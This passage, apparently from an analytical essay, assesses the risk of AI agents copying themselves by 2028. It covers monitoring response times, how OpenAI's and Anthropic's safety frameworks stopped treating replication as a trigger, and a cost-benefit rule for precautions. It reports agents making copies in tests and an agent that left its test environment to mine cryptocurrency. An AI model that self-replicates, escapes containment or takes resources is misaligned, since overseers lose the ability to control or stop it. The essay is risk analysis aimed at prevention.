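Jeff Watkins's judgment in Live Science that Mythos could not feasibly copy itself was reasonable in May 2026. It offers little reassurance about 2028, because smaller models keep catching up with larger ones. AISI estimates that the length of hacking tasks models can manage doubles every 4.7 months, so a year-old assessment of hacking ability covers models that could manage tasks only about a sixth as long as current models can.

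People also tend to judge defences by today's models. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags worrying activity. If staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. An hour is a quick response to a human intruder, but Palisade's agents needed only 30 to 60 minutes to make each copy. If copying gets faster, the same response time will allow more copies.

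A forecast of the risk from AI agents in 2028 should account for improvements in defence as well as in attack, which makes it less certain in both directions. Live in the Future mentions that Mozilla used AI agents to find 271 previously unknown flaws in its Firefox browser in one run. OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

### Did developers drop self-replication as a trigger?

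Live in the Future claims that, in the twelve months when Claude's score rose from 6% to 81%, Anthropic removed self-replication from the abilities that trigger stricter safeguards, and OpenAI reclassified it "as a research topic rather than a safety concern". The companies' documents and contemporary accounts support much of this, but not the timing.

OpenAI made its change on 15 April 2025, before those twelve months began. It split an older category, Model Autonomy, into three parts. Self-improvement stayed among the Tracked Categories, for which OpenAI sets thresholds and prepares safeguards. "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" became a Research Category, which has no thresholds. OpenAI explained that its account of how replication would cause severe harm was "not yet sufficiently mature", and it did not rule out moving replication back to the Tracked Categories.

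Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) described the update as "adding new categories for models that could self-replicate". *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objected that OpenAI had downgraded replication the same week RepliBench appeared. The critique is more accurate, because OpenAI's earlier framework had listed self-replication among its critical risks. OpenAI's reason for the downgrade has also since weakened, because researchers can now test the whole replication chain.

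But the Research Category leaves out replication that depends on an ability OpenAI tracks in another category. An agent that spread by breaking into well-protected machines would fall under cybersecurity. At the Critical level in that category, the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The gap therefore mainly concerns agents that spread without advanced hacking, for instance by renting servers with stolen money.

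OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to comply with laws in California and the European Union, and it covers part of this gap. Its highest level for loss of control includes models that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures". OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory, and self-replication doesn't appear in their descriptions. In August 2026 OpenAI also promised to revise the Preparedness Framework, so how that framework treats replication may change again.

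Anthropic stopped using replication as a trigger even earlier, in October 2024, seven months before Claude Opus 4 came out. Its 2023 policy had linked level 3 to tasks involving autonomous replication. According to *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post about the October 2024 version, the rewrite kept only a note in brackets that replication may deserve attention. AGORA, a database of AI policies, summarizes the same version in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy*, and that summary links level 3 only to weapons and autonomous research.

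Live in the Future dates the final removal to version 3.0, from February 2026. Anthropic's list of changes (2026) calls that version "a comprehensive rewrite" but records no decision about replication.

Even the old trigger was less direct than it sounds, because the warning line Anthropic used in its tests covered only five tasks, not the full range of replication tasks in the policy. According to a discussion of *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, each of the five would take an expert two to eight hours. A model crossed the line by solving at least half of the five tasks, and one success in ten attempts counted as solving a task.

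The charge is roughly right about the result, since replication alone no longer appears to trigger stricter safeguards at either company. But it is wrong in claiming that the companies relaxed their rules as the scores rose. Neither company is therefore likely to announce that a model has crossed a replication threshold, so the lack of an announcement is very weak evidence of safety.

A written trigger also works only if the company keeps to it. Klein told Amodei in 2024 that he was sceptical of such policies, because the moment to stop would come when far more money was at stake. His doubt was justified in Anthropic's case. Fortune reports that in February 2026 the company dropped its promise never to train a system without a guarantee that its safety measures were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop by itself.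 OpenAI's pause in August is a counterexample, but it was short and followed a serious incident.

### Acting on a small probability

People don't need to think a replicator is likely before they take precautions. In money terms, a precaution is worth its cost if

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the probability of the harm, *r* is the share of that risk the precaution removes, *L* is the loss and *c* is the cost. Suppose that a replicator would cause $1 billion of damage and that a precaution removes a tenth of the risk. At 5%, it is worth up to $5 million. At 7.3%, it is worth up to $7.3 million. A precaution that costs $1 million is a good idea on either estimate, and one that costs $100 million is a bad idea on both, so there may be no need to settle the argument between 5% and 7.3%.

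Some precautions take little effort and are useful even if no replicator appears. Live in the Future recommends removing permissions that agents don't need and requiring human approval before they transfer files or open network connections. Both measures also protect against ordinary criminals and mistakes. Long pauses in development are far more disruptive, so they need a higher probability or a much larger possible loss to justify them.

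Waiting for proof is also risky, because people may be unable to recall a population of copies once it is established. Amodei told Klein he hoped that people would see the dangers demonstrated convincingly "without something actually bad happening". Better experiments, such as a replication test on a monitored network, are one way to provide such a demonstration, and they would cost little by AI companies' standards.

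### Observations that should change the estimate

Strong evidence that copying is becoming more dangerous would include:

- Investigators confirm that a population of copies is sustaining itself on machines with different owners.
- A small model completes the whole copying cycle by itself on password-protected devices.
- Agents in a test spread through a network whose defenders are trying to stop them.
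- Agents on ordinary tasks repeatedly obtain money or computing power without being told to. Live Science mentions one report from December 2025, in which scientists linked with Alibaba described an experimental agent that left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency.
- The weights of a leading closed model turn up outside its developer's systems, particularly if an agent moved them.

Concern about copying should fall if:

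- small models match GLM-5.2's general score but still fail its replication test
- defenders in repeated tests remove agents before they make a second copy
- the cheap devices that botnets rely on become much harder to enter
- investigators search actively through 2027 and find only copies that people launched.

For biological and chemical weapons, concern should rise if a large randomized trial finds that novices with current models complete a whole sequence of laboratory work far more often than novices without them. It should rise much more if an agent on an unrelated task tries to order dangerous materials or hire somebody to handle them. A developer might report that a model had met OpenAI's Critical condition of completing the full production of a biological threat without human intervention. That would be extremely serious if the developer had safely demonstrated the capability, and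 less serious if the developer just couldn't rule it out. Concern should fall if a large trial with current models again finds little benefit, or if suppliers reliably stop test orders placed by agents.

For cyber weapons, these observations would matter most:

- Concern should rise if agents keep succeeding on a range like Zero Energy after AISI adds defenders who respond to alerts, or if an open-weight model matches Astra there.
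- It should rise further if logs from a real attack show that an agent chose the target and carried out most of the steps without human approval.
- It should fall if defenders stop most attacks on such a range, or if software companies use AI to repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.
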